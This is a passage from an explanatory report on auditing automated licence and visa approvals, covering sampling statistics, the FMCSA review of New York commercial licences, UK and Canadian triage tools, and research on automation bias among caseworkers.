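40,000 × 0.005 × 5 = 1,000

The public is exposed to all 1,000 wrong licences at once, although the authority might describe this as 200 errors a year. Inspections reduce the number only if they can detect the fault. If inspectors find and cancel a fifth of the remaining wrong licences each year, starting the year after issue, the total levels off at about 670.

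Shorter licences don't necessarily reduce the number of wrong licences in force. If the authority renews 40,000 five-year licences a year, it has 200,000 licence holders. If it renewed all of them every year with the same error rate, it would make 1,000 wrong decisions a year and still have 1,000 wrong licences in force. Each error would expire sooner, though only if the next renewal didn't repeat it.

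Whether a wrong approval is repeated at renewal depends on its cause. Someone who got a wrong licence through a clerk's isolated mistake will probably get the right decision next time, but if a faulty rule was responsible, the same people may get wrong licences at every renewal.

Correcting the rule stops new errors but leaves licences already granted in error in force. Suppose the authority discovers the fault at the end of the seventh year, fixes the software that day and cancels no licences.

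| End of year | Wrong licences issued so far | Wrong licences in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 7 (rule corrected) | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 1,400 | 800 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 400 |
| 12 | 1,400 | 0 |

If the authority tests only new renewals in the eighth year, it will find no errors from this cause, even though 800 people still hold wrong licences.

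## Auditing approvals that nobody reviewed

The authority with 1,000 wrong licences in force could have found the fault years earlier by reviewing some of the renewals its software had cleared.

The cases staff already see don't show how many improper applications were approved without review. In the example of 50,000 renewals, a detector that cleared 600 improper ones instead of 60 could produce the same 1,634 flags, 140 of them correct. Appeals don't show this either, because an authority that wins 95% of them has some evidence that its refusals are sound but none about its approvals.

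### Drawing the sample

To learn about the cleared group, the authority needs an audit sample, which means that it draws cleared cases at random and staff review them in full. The procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as an error and what error rate would stop automatic approval. An authority that waits for the result can choose a limit that it happens to meet.
2. List every application the software cleared in the period and have a random number generator pick the sample. The formulas below don't work if a manager picks typical files.
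3. Remove the software's result from each file, and mix in some applications that it flagged. Reviewers who know that every file has already passed will expect to find nothing.
4. Have staff decide each application as if it had just arrived, and check documents with whoever issued them. For some files they should also telephone or visit, because the wedding café's form would pass any review done at a desk.
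5. Record each error and its cause, have a second person confirm it, and estimate the residual error rate.

Applicants can keep their licences in the meantime, so the audit needn't delay anyone.

### What a clean sample shows

If staff review n cases and find no errors, the best single estimate of the error rate is zero. The true rate could be higher, and a short calculation gives an upper limit.

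If a share p of the cleared group is wrong, a randomly drawn case is in order with probability 1 − p, and all n cases are in order with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit, often called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications. Some statisticians prefer a stricter version, such as the University of York's, which uses 0.025 in place of 0.05 and raises the limit to about 3.7/n.

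In the running example, the software cleared 48,366 renewals, of which 60 (0.124%) were improper, but the authority doesn't know this. If it reviews 300 of them and finds none improper, it can conclude that the rate is below about 1%. That could still mean as many as 484 improper renewals, eight times the true number. At the true rate, 69% of samples of 300 would contain no improper renewals.

The authority needs a sample of 1,500 cases with no improper renewals to show that the rate is below 0.2%. But a sample that size would contain about two improper renewals on average, and would contain none only about 16% of the time. The authority will therefore probably fail to prove that its rate is below 0.2%, even though the real rate is well below that. For an 80% chance of success, it would have to allow for some errors and review roughly 14,000 cases, nearly three in ten of those it cleared.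 Random sampling is good at ruling out a high error rate, but proving a very low one requires reviewing many more cases.

A standard sample size can therefore mislead. JD Supra's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample* criticises lawyers who use 95% confidence and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which takes about 385 cases, whatever their data look like. That margin is adequate for an error rate near 50%, but 5% of this cleared group is more than 2,400 licences.

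*A Look at the Rule of Three* states that the formula also assumes independent trials. A faulty rule produces errors in batches, but this isn't a problem if the authority draws single cases from the whole period. If staff instead take all of one Tuesday's approvals, they would miss a fault that lasted from Wednesday to Friday.

### Deciding when to stop

When a sample does contain errors, the upper limit rises. The table gives the possible results of reviewing 1,500 of the 48,366 cleared renewals.

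| Improper renewals found | 95% upper limit | Wrong licences at that limit | Chance of this result at the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 97 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.32% | 153 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.42% | 203 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.52% | 250 | 17% |
| 4 or more | 0.61% or higher | 295 or more | 12% |

Suppose the authority will not tolerate a rate above 0.5%, or about 242 wrong licences. It could continue automatic approval only if the upper limit is below 0.5%, which means the audit can find at most two errors. This rule protects the public, but at the true rate of 0.124% the software would fail the audit 29% of the time. With an audit every quarter, the authority would probably halt a good system at least once a year.

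The agency could instead switch the software off only when the sample gives strong evidence that the error rate is above 0.5%, which takes at least 13 errors in 1,500 cases. But if the true rate were 0.8%, meaning 387 wrong licences, 58% of audits would find fewer than 13 errors and the software would stay on.

The choice depends on who bears the burden of proof, but a second sample makes the trade-off less severe. The authority keeps the system on if the first 1,500 cases contain at most two errors. Otherwise, it reviews another 1,500 and keeps the system on only if the 3,000 cases together contain at most eight. Under this rule, a system at the true rate stays on about 99% of the time, and one with an error rate of 0.5% stays on only about 5% of the time.

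The error rate shouldn't be the only trigger for action. If staff find one licence with the wrong date because of a default setting, they should switch that setting off the same day, even if the overall error rate is low. FMCSA takes a similar view of state licensing. In its final letter to New York, it repeated a position from 1993 that a state does not meet a standard by following it 80% of the time. Any departure counts against a state that also lacks controls to give reasonable assurance of compliance.

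### New York's 200 records

FMCSA judged 107 of 200 New York records non-compliant, or 53.5%. For a rate near the middle of the scale, the usual 95% interval is

0.535 ± 1.96 × √(0.535 × 0.465 / 200) = 0.535 ± 0.069

or roughly 47% to 60%. Applied to the 32,606 licences and learner's permits then in force, this would be between about 15,200 and 19,700.

The interval is valid only if the sample was random. FMCSA wrote that it "sampled" the records but did not explain how it chose them. The review began in July 2025, but two of the transactions date from October and November, so FMCSA can't have drawn the whole sample at the start. The first two entries on its list have the same issue date and the same expiry date, which would be unlikely in a random sample and may be a copying error. If reviewers picked a disproportionate number of licences that did not meet the REAL ID standard, to which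 the eight-year default applied, 53.5% is too high for the whole group.

The total is uncertain too. FMCSA sampled licences, but the 32,606 includes learner's permits, and by March 2026 New York put the number of holders at about 25,000. FMCSA's own claim that "likely thousands" of drivers held non-compliant licences is safer.

FMCSA's *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2025) reports that about one in four of the licences sampled in California were non-compliant, but it gives no sample size, which makes the figure harder to use. With 100 randomly chosen records, the 95% confidence interval would be about 17% to 33%, and with 1,000 it would be about 22% to 28%.

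In New York, the definition of an error mattered far more than the sample size. The State of New York's *Petition for Review* (2026) argued that FMCSA had misread its own rules, and did not mention the sample. Rahman reported that a federal appeals court sided with the state in November 2026, so the long expiry dates no longer counted as errors under the old rules. That leaves one unexplained record in the same sample of 200, or 0.5%, with an interval from about 0.01% to 2.8%.

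FMCSA wrote that New York's practice "went undetected in prior sample sets". But if a practice affects half of the records, a random sample of ten will include at least one example 99.9% of the time. Either the earlier samples left these licences out or nobody compared the dates, and a larger sample of the same kind would not have helped in either case.

### How lawyers test their discards

Lawyers face much the same problem when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. Each side must hand over the documents that the other side has validly requested. When there are millions of documents to search, software predicts which ones are relevant, and people read those. The rest go into a discard pile that nobody reads. A relevant document left in that pile is like a wrong approval, because the other side doesn't know it exists and so can't complain.

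The usual check is an elusion test. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes it as a random sample of the documents that the party plans neither to produce nor to have people review. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the share in the whole set. An audit sample of applications cleared without review works the same way.

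Lawyers have argued about this test for years. Their main objection, which licensing authorities can learn from, is that relevant documents also get lost outside the unread pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an example with 5 million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and nobody read the other 4 million. A sample of the unread pile suggests that it contains 80,000 relevant documents, so the review seems to have found 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the other two piles show that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 relevant documents and that only 225,000 of those they accepted were relevant. The review therefore found 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

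In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave compared two ways of reviewing 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. In one, a 24-person team worked with software that chose which documents they read. An elusion test, which samples the documents left unread, found nothing relevant, so the team appeared to have found 100% of the relevant documents. An expert then reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without seeing the earlier decisions, and estimated that the team had found 64%. The elusion test could not detect relevant documents that the team had read and rejected. A generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents in the same collection, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*.

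For a licensing authority, the equivalent blind spot is the flagged applications that staff approve. Suppose there are 200 improper renewals, and staff wrongly approve 40 of the 140 that the detector flagged. An audit of the cleared group would still measure that group's residual error rate correctly. But if the authority used the audit to judge the whole process, it would conclude that the process stops 70% of improper renewals, when it stops only 50%.

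Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out a design that avoids this. In a dispute over chicken prices, the court ordered parties that used such software to draw 500 documents that the review had found relevant, 500 that reviewers had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded. An expert reviews all 3,000 in one mixed batch, without knowing where any of them came from. The party then scales up each sample:

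relevant documents in a pile ≈ size of the pile × relevant documents in its sample ÷ size of its sample

If many important documents remain in the rejected piles, the review continues and the party repeats the test. Under the order, finding 70% to 80% of relevant documents is consistent with a good review, but the decision also depends on what the missed documents contain. An authority should likewise look at what each wrong approval allowed, because one bus driver with an undisclosed heart condition could matter more than ten cafés with undeclared catering.

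Other courts have since required this design. According to ACEDS, judges in cases about Uber and about insulin prices rejected proposals to sample only the discards.

### Finding errors that a random sample misses

An audit sample will usually contain more wrong approvals if staff draw more of it from the cases where they know errors are likely. In the earlier example, an authority widened its rules and automatically approved 8,000 applications. Of these, 5,000 met the old rules (10 were wrongly approved) and 3,000 met only the new ones (70 were wrongly approved). A simple random sample of 400 would contain about 4 wrong approvals. If staff took 300 of the 400 from the applications that met only the new rules, the sample would contain about 7.

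The authority must then weight the results. If staff find no errors among the 100 older-type cases and 7 among the 300 new ones, the estimate for the whole group is

(5,000 × 0 + 3,000 × 7/300) / 8,000 = 0.9%

Dividing 7 by 400 would give 1.75%, about twice as high, because the sample contains too many risky cases. The same method suits licences where a mistake could kill someone, even if mistakes there are rare.

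Staff can find some errors without sampling. If they can write the error as a rule, such as "the licence expires after the holder's authorised stay", a query can test every record in the database. Suppose five of the 48,366 renewals have this fault. A random sample of 1,500 has about a 15% chance of including even one, but the query lists all five. FMCSA ordered New York to identify every unexpired licence with the fault, which can't be done from a sample, but the state refused. California, facing similar findings, revoked 17,000 licences, according to Transport Topics' *New York, California React Differently to FMCSA CDL Threats*.

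A query needs both facts in usable form. If the database holds only a scan of the driver's work card, a clerk or a vision model must first extract the date. Someone must also check the matches, because a driver may have renewed the card since then. A query finds only the errors that somebody has thought to look for, so it works best after a random sample has revealed the first example.

Auditors can plant test applications with a known fault to check whether the software catches it. For the SolarAPP+ voltage check that "wasn't running correctly", a tester could have submitted an invented roof in a cold town, with panels that reach 56 volts and a shutdown device rated for 55, and seen the software approve it. For a fixed rule, one test just above the limit and one just below may be enough. A language model needs many more because its errors are less consistent. If it passes all 60 tests with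 blurry expiry dates, its failure rate on such scans is probably below about 5%, by the rule of three.

Planted cases can't show how often real applicants make the same mistake. The authority also has to stop planted cases before they become real licences. If it wants to test staff as well as software, it has to include some in the ordinary queue.

Later inspections can find faults that no document mentions, such as the café's van full of wedding food. But inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so their results can't be used to estimate the fault rate in the cleared group unless some visits are random. An inspection also shows only the conditions on the day, so a kitchen that fails in October may have been clean when the council renewed its licence in March.

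| Method | Errors it finds well | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit sample | Common errors of any kind that a full review can detect | Rare errors |
| Heavier sampling of risky groups | Errors under new rules or with serious consequences | Errors in groups wrongly thought safe |
| Query of every record | Errors that staff can write as a rule | Errors nobody has thought of, facts not in the data |
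| Planted applications | Failures of a particular check | Faults the testers did not plant |
| Later inspections | False or outdated declarations | Faults that leave no physical trace |

### Mistakes by the auditors

An audit finds only the errors its reviewers recognise. If they notice 80% of errors, the upper limit on the error rate for a sample with no errors found rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, so a sample of 300 such files shows only that the rate is below 1.25%. The authority can estimate the detection rate by adding files with known faults without telling the reviewers. If they catch 16 out of 20, their detection rate is about 80%, though 20 files give only a rough figure.

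False alarms are a bigger problem when real errors are rare. In a sample of 1,500 from the cleared group, staff should find about two improper renewals. If they also misjudge 0.5% of proper ones, they will wrongly report seven or eight more. The estimated error rate would then be about five times the true rate, and the authority might shut down a system because of its auditors' mistakes. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent error.

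Auditors can also record the wrong reason for an error. In five of New York's six cases with missing papers, documents that appeared to settle the case showed that the licence expired after the driver's authorised stay ended, so FMCSA still counted it as a violation. An auditor who recorded only "non-compliant" would have missed that the reason had changed, and would have sent the state looking for missing checks when the problem was the expiry date.

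Federal auditing of the states has had weaknesses for some time. An inspector general's report, *FMCSA Has Gaps and Challenges in Its Oversight of CDL Disqualification Regulations*, found that the annual reviews lacked adequate quality control to verify that state programmes met federal requirements.

Careful reviewers also disagree with each other. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) compared seven teams that had reviewed the same legal documents and found low agreement, with no team clearly better than the others. Licence rules are often more definite than the test of whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit, but two officials may still disagree about whether a kitchen is "suitable". For such questions, an authority could have two people review each file separately and count an approval as wrong only if it was outside the range of reasonable decisions.

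### The cost in staff time

If a full review takes 30 minutes, an audit of 1,500 renewals takes 750 hours, or a little under half a year of one person's work. Reviewing all 48,366 cleared renewals would take about 24,000 hours, so the audit uses about 3% of the time that automation saves, which seems reasonable. Asking schools and courts to confirm documents would take more time, and visits would take much more.

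Small authorities have to audit a larger share of their approvals, because the sample needed depends mainly on the error rate they want to rule out and much less on how many licences they issue. A council that clears 2,000 renewals would still need to check about 280 of them, and find no errors, to show that fewer than 1% are wrong. That is 14% of the renewals it cleared, compared with 0.6% for the large authority. Several councils that use the same software and rules could share one audit, but the combined result might hide a problem at one of them.

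AI could reduce the cost by reading every cleared file and passing the doubtful ones to staff. Given the results of the opioid archive study, a model might well find errors that tired reviewers miss. Staff would still need to review a random sample of the files it doesn't flag, or the authority would have a second group of cleared files that nobody had examined.

These audits depend on keeping the evidence. FMCSA's *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2026) explains that the agency's September 2025 rule required states to keep application documents for at least two years. FMCSA's *Non-Domiciled Commercial Driver's License Records* estimates that collecting and storing them takes 15 minutes per response. Two years is long enough for non-domiciled commercial licences, which now generally last at most one year. But an auditor who reviews an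 eight-year licence in its fourth year may find only a database entry recording that somebody checked the documents.

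## Keeping hard cases with staff

An audit finds wrong approvals only after the software has made them. An authority can prevent some by having staff decide the applications that the software is likely to get wrong, but this requires the software to detect hard cases that it can't decide.

### Recognising a hard case

The simplest method is to list the features that always send an application to an experienced officer. In British visitor visa applications, a "yes" to any question about criminality is one such feature, according to the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V)) (accessible)* (2023). A council could treat any kitchen that cooks for a hospital the same way. Such a list works only when applicants answer truthfully.

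Conflicting records are another sign that a case should go to staff. If the form lists one conviction and court records show two, the program shouldn't pick the answer that lets the application through. Partial matches need a person too. The British system compares the last nine digits of an applicant's telephone number with numbers from earlier frauds, because people write dialling codes in different ways. An officer then checks whether the whole number matches.

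A model can also output a probability for each reading. For the expiry date on a smudged work card, it might give 2028 a probability of 93% and 2026 a probability of 6%. The authority might send every reading below 98% to a clerk. This works only if the percentages are accurate, so that about 98 of every 100 dates read with 98% confidence are correct. Staff can test this by checking a few hundred readings against the originals. Even an accurate percentage applies only to the question the model answered, which in JM's case would have been too narrow.

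Some applicants ask officials to use discretion. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution* (2025), on visas for refugees' families, told junior officers to pass an application to more senior staff if the applicant relied on the human right to family life or asked for permission outside the immigration rules. Software may miss such a request if the applicant makes it in a covering letter and the form has no box for it.

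The hardest cases to recognise are those that no rule covers, because nobody can list them in advance. The triage system's default determines what happens to them.

### What to do with everything else

A program can approve every application that shows no warning sign, or only those that fit a description of a routine case. The two designs handle new kinds of applications differently. If a café applies to deliver food by drone, the first program approves the application because it shows no warning sign. The second sends it to an officer because no description of a routine café mentions drones.

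The second design is safer. If it sends too many files to staff, the queue grows and somebody complains, whereas the first design's mistakes go unnoticed.

Sending every unclear case to an officer by default can take a lot of staff time, though. Suppose that out of 10,000 applications, 6,000 fit the description of a routine case, 500 show a warning sign and 3,500 do neither. An officer who decides 25 applications a day would need 140 working days for the 3,500. Automatically approving the 6,000 saves 240 days, and approving the 3,500 as well would save 380, so the cautious default gives up more than a third of the possible saving.

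Staff can shrink the unrecognised group by studying the applications in it. If 1,000 of the 3,500 are farm shops with ordinary kitchens, staff can write a description of a routine farm shop. They should then audit the farm shops separately, as with any widened rule.

### The UK's routing tool

The Home Office's Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), which replaced the streaming tool, uses fixed rules to sort visitor visa applications into complex and non-complex, and an officer decides every application.

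The tool began in August 2020 as a manual checklist, according to Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, a report by the UK's immigration inspector. Staff looked for four favourable features:

- travel to the UK or Ireland, or residence in most of Europe, in the past five years
- a trip that costs the applicant no more than 10% of their stated annual income
- two years of employment for the applicant or whoever is paying
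- a stay of less than a month

An application with at least three features was non-complex. For example, a teacher who has never been abroad might want to spend two weeks with a sister in Leeds. The teacher has had the same job for ten years, and the trip would cost 8% of a year's income. That application has three features, so it would be non-complex. If a higher air fare raised the cost to 12%, it would become complex.

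A database has done most of the sorting since November 2021. Under the Home Office guidance of May 2023, it works in three steps:

1. It compares the application with risk profiles and with contact details from earlier frauds. A match makes the application complex.
2. It looks for a single strong feature. A criminal record makes the application complex, and a history of trips that complied with UK immigration law can make it non-complex.
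3. It counts nine weaker favourable features. An application with at least three is non-complex if officials can check one of them against objective evidence or their own records. Every other application is complex.

The last rule is the cautious default. According to the guidance, these applications may not be difficult, but the tool couldn't determine whether they were. The nine features are secret.

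Nationality can still count against an applicant if a minister has authorised it. Neal found 41 risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that classed applications as complex. One applied to everyone of a certain nationality who sought a six-month visa at a certain centre, on the grounds that about 6% of such visitors had later claimed asylum. The inspectors thought this profile was too broad.

Junior officers handle the non-complex applications. They may grant a visa but not refuse one. They must pass the application to a senior officer if evidence is missing or looks irregular, if they suspect modern slavery, or if they have "any other doubts about the evidence presented". The last condition lets an officer escalate a problem that the others don't cover.

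A junior officer, like Canada's approve-only tools, can therefore only grant an application or escalate it, and the targets favour granting. Neal reports that junior officers had to decide 40 to 50 applications a day, and that the ones they escalated didn't count. An officer who spent 15 minutes on a suspicious bank statement and then escalated the application got no credit, but would have got credit for granting the visa. The Home Office could remove this incentive by counting an escalation as a decision.

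Officers escalated 529 (about 15%) of the 3,620 applications from 1 November 2022 that started as non-complex. Escalation meant a longer wait for the applicant.

| Route | Applications | Took more than 15 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-complex throughout | 3,091 | 7.5% |
| Complex from the start | 2,660 | 48% |
| Passed up by a junior officer | 529 | 66% |

### The 2023 inspection

Neal's team checked 100 randomly chosen applications. The tool had routed 99 of them correctly under its own criteria and sent one to a junior officer by mistake. The inspectors thought junior officers should have passed three others up to a more senior officer. They concluded that routing was generally accurate.

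The test found four problems in 100 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Three of the four were human errors. The test also shows only that the tool followed its criteria, not that the criteria separate hard applications from easy ones.

Officers were less impressed than the inspectors, and one had "no faith" in the tool's results. They mostly blamed data entry. Clerks had to type in some facts, including incomes, which they first converted into pounds. Their target was 50 applications a day in Liverpool and 70 in Croydon. One clerk told the inspectors, "we are just looking for trigger words". Clerks in Liverpool received an email instructing them to leave out income from relatives and investments. Leaving it out could change an applicant's route.

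The first-line checks that should have caught such problems were weak. Reviewers were supposed to check 10% of decisions every day, but checked fewer when many new staff arrived. In Croydon, one person was responsible for checking all the clerks' work. Officers often corrected a clerk's error themselves because that was quicker than reporting it, so managers couldn't see which errors recurred. Junior officers also rarely heard what happened to applications they had escalated, so they couldn't learn which of their doubts were justified.

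Extra checks on selected applications seemed to work better. Croydon's checking team found 80 to 100 forgeries in one week. At one office, though, a risk profile created so much work that managers had officers decide first and send only the applications they wanted to grant for checks. This is an efficient way to prevent wrong approvals, but it let officers refuse people because of suspicions that nobody had verified.

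The Home Office (2023) accepted all five of Neal's recommendations, made the tool permanent and issued new instructions for first-line checks. In its May guidance, it also tells visa offices to check whether a random sample of at least 10% of visa recipients complied, for example by looking at exit records. These checks can reveal wrong approvals that went unnoticed, but they won't catch a visitor who used a forged bank statement and went home on time.

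No later inspection appears to have repeated the routing test. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) discussed the tool again in the report on overstayers cited earlier, which records the Home Office's position that CARS only routes applications. An inspection of skilled worker visas should report in December 2026, but ICIBI's *Inspection announcement* (2026) doesn't mention routing.

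### Canada's second check

Global Affairs Canada reviewed one of Canada's eligibility tools before its launch in November 2023. The tool uses fixed rules, with no AI, to assess eligibility for work permits under the International Experience Canada programme. The reviewers had no significant concerns about its accuracy. Officers still make the final decision, however, and the reviewers worried that an officer who knows the tool has approved someone's eligibility might be less strict about admissibility, which the tool doesn't examine.

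The immigration department, IRCC, gave two main answers. Staff would fully assess a random sample of applications by hand twice a week, and the user manual would leave out the rules the tool uses to sort applications.

The manual does little to reduce the risk the reviewers described. It keeps officers from learning what the tool looks for, but they can still see that it approved the applicant. The sample is more useful because it can reveal wrong eligibility approvals, but it can't show whether officers have become lax about admissibility unless someone compares the results. IRCC could hide the tool's approval from the officers who assess the sample and check whether they find more admissibility problems than their colleagues find in similar files. If they find twice as many, their colleagues are probably relying on the tool.

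IRCC also saw a risk in the other direction, that officers would refuse more of the applications the tool had not approved.

Britain and Canada differ on how much to tell officers about risk. British senior officers can look up the risk profile behind a complex rating, and one manager told Neal that officers who don't know about a risk won't necessarily make the right decision. Canada withholds such information to keep officers' judgement independent. The better choice probably depends on what the software found. If a telephone number appeared in three forged applications, the officer needs to know and can check it. A "high risk" rating gives the officer nothing to check and may still influence the decision.

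### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

In the best recent experiment, reported in *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 nonprofit caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions each about California's food benefit rules. A control group of 31 answered alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

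The caseworkers' accuracy rose by 27 percentage points with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, and by 8 points with the worst. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, for example from 75% when caseworkers answered alone to 25% when they saw the suggestion.

This matters for licensing because routine applications are like the easy questions. An officer who would otherwise notice an expired certificate may miss it if the software has marked the file as in order.

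The caseworkers also ignored good advice. On hard questions, the control group got 22% right, and those with a chatbot that was always correct got 65%, although they could have scored 100% by copying its answers. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers couldn't tell which suggestions to trust.

The participants advise applicants and don't decide cases. They also had to answer without looking anything up. More than a third failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work. Licensing officers with the file in front of them might do better. But they might see one wrong approval in 500, and so have less reason to be suspicious than someone whose chatbot is wrong every few questions.

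Other research suggests that deference depends on the person and the setting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The public switched their answers more often, whatever kind of advice they got. The cadets paid more attention to evidence of the adviser's reliability, such as its error rate. Their training may explain this, but the experiment didn't test the cause.

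Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found from transcripts of real discussions that child welfare caseworkers disregarded mid-range risk scores (*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*). If licensing officers do the same, scores will be of little use in the borderline cases that most need a person. Officials may also follow advice selectively, for instance when it fits a stereotype about the applicant.

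The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes two forms of automation bias, in which people act on a system's wrong advice or overlook problems it fails to flag. The second is the greater danger in licensing because when the system misses a defect, the officer usually receives the file with no warning.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that requiring them to do so makes things worse, because it gives a "false sense of security" that leads agencies to adopt flawed algorithms they would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

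There is evidence that people can add something. In Gosciak and colleagues' study, caseworkers were more accurate with even a poor chatbot than without one, and Neal's inspectors watched British officers decide applications without considering the tool's rating. But Green's argument is persuasive where an authority treats an officer's signature as proof that the tool is safe. With Canada's work permits, for example, the officer who signs may not have examined eligibility. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*.

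An authority can measure how much its officers' checks add by planting files with known faults, marking half of the files as cleared by the software, and comparing how many faults officers find in each half.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

People searching for something, such as a weapon in a suitcase X-ray, tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. After hundreds of harmless suitcases, they look less carefully and give up sooner. Licensing officers probably do the same when few applications have problems.

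Officers may miss more improper applications when these make up a smaller share of the queue, which is a reason not to send them everything. Suppose software flags 1,000 applications, of which 100 are improper, and officers catch 90 of them. The authority then adds 4,000 unrecognised applications to the queue, of which 20 are improper. The queue now has 120 improper applications, but their share has fallen from 10% to 2.4%. If officers' catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, they will find 96, only six more than before, after 4,000 extra reviews. If it falls below 75%, they will find fewer than the original 90.

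The cautious default is still right, but the authority should keep the two groups in separate queues so that officers who open a flagged file know that such files are often improper. Planting faults in the other queue helps because it makes faults there less rare.

### What applicants can see

In Canada, applicants can't see how the software sorted them. If they could, they might notice routing mistakes. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official documents on IRCC's tool for overseas visitor visas with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

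The documents describe the tool, a decision tree, as easy to interpret. IRCC rejected more complex kinds of model because they are harder to explain. But the published impact assessment gives little detail on which features the tool uses or how it defines a complex case. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions require a long answer.

The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums about immigration to Canada and grouped them by topic. About 5% clearly concerned visitor visas. In these posts, applicants compared bank balances, waiting times and refusal letters to guess what the department wanted. One wrote that a friend had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour layover, and that the visa officer had found the friend's finances insufficient.

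The study draws on posts by Reddit users, who are not typical applicants. Neither they nor the researchers knew how the tool had sorted any particular application, so the study shows that applicants can't tell what the triage did, but it doesn't show that the triage treated them badly.

Das and colleagues point out that the forums help people with common cases most, because someone else has usually had the same problem. Applicants with unusual cases find the least advice, and they are the ones who most need an officer's attention. Das and colleagues also warn that applicants who guess at the criteria may present themselves misleadingly to fit them, which gives officers more work.

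Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification, and that the records they can get don't clearly show whether automated triage played a role. IRCC replied that its tools don't make or alter decisions and that refused applicants get written reasons.

Publishing every rule would help dishonest applicants too. But an authority could tell each applicant which queue they are in and let them ask to speak to an officer. The form had no box for the café owner's weddings, but the owner might then mention them to the officer.

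### When staff see only hard cases

When software takes over the easy applications, the ones left for staff take longer on average. Suppose an officer spends about seven and a half hours a day deciding 40 applications, 36 easy ones at 8 minutes each and 4 hard ones at 40 minutes each. With only hard ones left, the officer can decide about 11 in the same time. A manager who sees output fall from 40 to 11 may ask for 20, which would leave about 22 minutes for each hard application instead of 40.

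Hard cases also need experienced people, who are difficult to find quickly. After the pandemic, the Home Office got its non-complex queue under control sooner than its complex one. It had recruited many new officers, but Neal found that too few officers could assess complex applications.

New officers usually learn on easy cases. Someone who has read 5,000 ordinary bank statements will notice a strange one, but an officer who has seen only difficult files may not know what an ordinary file looks like. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, a report for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, warns that AI tools can erode an agency's institutional knowledge and add to its workers' load. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that people in highly automated jobs gradually lose the ability to detect errors, especially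 when questioning the system is more trouble than it seems worth.

Britain's tool avoids part of this problem because people still decide the easy applications. An authority that approves easy applications automatically can still give some to officers. It could use the random sample it needs for audits, if every officer took a share. Some of these files should look like any others in the queue, so that officers practise under ordinary conditions.

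Managers' knowledge of their staff is also worth keeping. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm assigned them. Suggested completion dates, tested separately, raised that share by about 4 points. Enforcement cases differ from licence applications, but a licensing manager may also know which staff are good at reading foreign tax returns.

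Targets should reflect the time a case needs, so that an officer gets more credit for a disputed eyesight test than for a change of address. Officers should also hear what happened to the cases they passed up. Where software gives advice on a hard case, the officer can write down a provisional decision before seeing the advice. According to research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the most effective designs against automation bias make people think critically about the software's output and verify it independently. Writing down a provisional decision takes a few extra minutes per file, but leaves a record of how often officers changed their minds after seeing the advice and whether they were right to.

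## What the law requires of automated licensing

An authority that wants software to approve renewals has to check administrative law, which determines whether a public decision needs an official, and data protection law, which limits what a computer may decide about a person. The requirements vary by country and licence. Legislators wrote most of these rules to protect people from unfair refusals, so the rules offer much less protection against wrong approvals.

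### Decisions that software may make alone

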